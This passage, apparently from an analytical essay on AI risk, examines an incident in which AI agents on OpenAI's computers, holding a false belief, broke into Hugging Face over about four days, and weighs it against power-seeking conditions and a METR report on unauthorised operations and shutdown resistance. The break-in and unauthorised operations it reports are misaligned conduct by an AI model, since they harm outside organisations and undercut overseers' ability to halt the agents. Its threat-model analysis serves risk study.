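The agents came close to meeting several of Carlsmith's conditions for seeking power. They made plans, acted on them, recovered from many setbacks and looked for access that would help with later steps. They did this for about four days while holding a false belief, pursuing different tasks and sometimes undoing each other's work. They were coherent enough to break into a well-defended company, though they were far from ideal agents.

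The agents had no shared aim that would outlast the test. They worked together because many of them faced the same obstacle at once, and the main coordinator seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face when the attack produced nothing useful about the test. Agents trying to take control of a country would have to agree on what to do with it, and facing the same obstacle would not produce that agreement.

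The agents also had no secure place to run, because they depended on OpenAI's computers, and a single unexplained event stopped most of them. A few months earlier, according to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, agents at four leading AI companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but could not have made them robust against a determined effort to shut them down. In July, the agents on OpenAI's computers faced no such effort until Hugging Face cut them off, and they then had no effective response.
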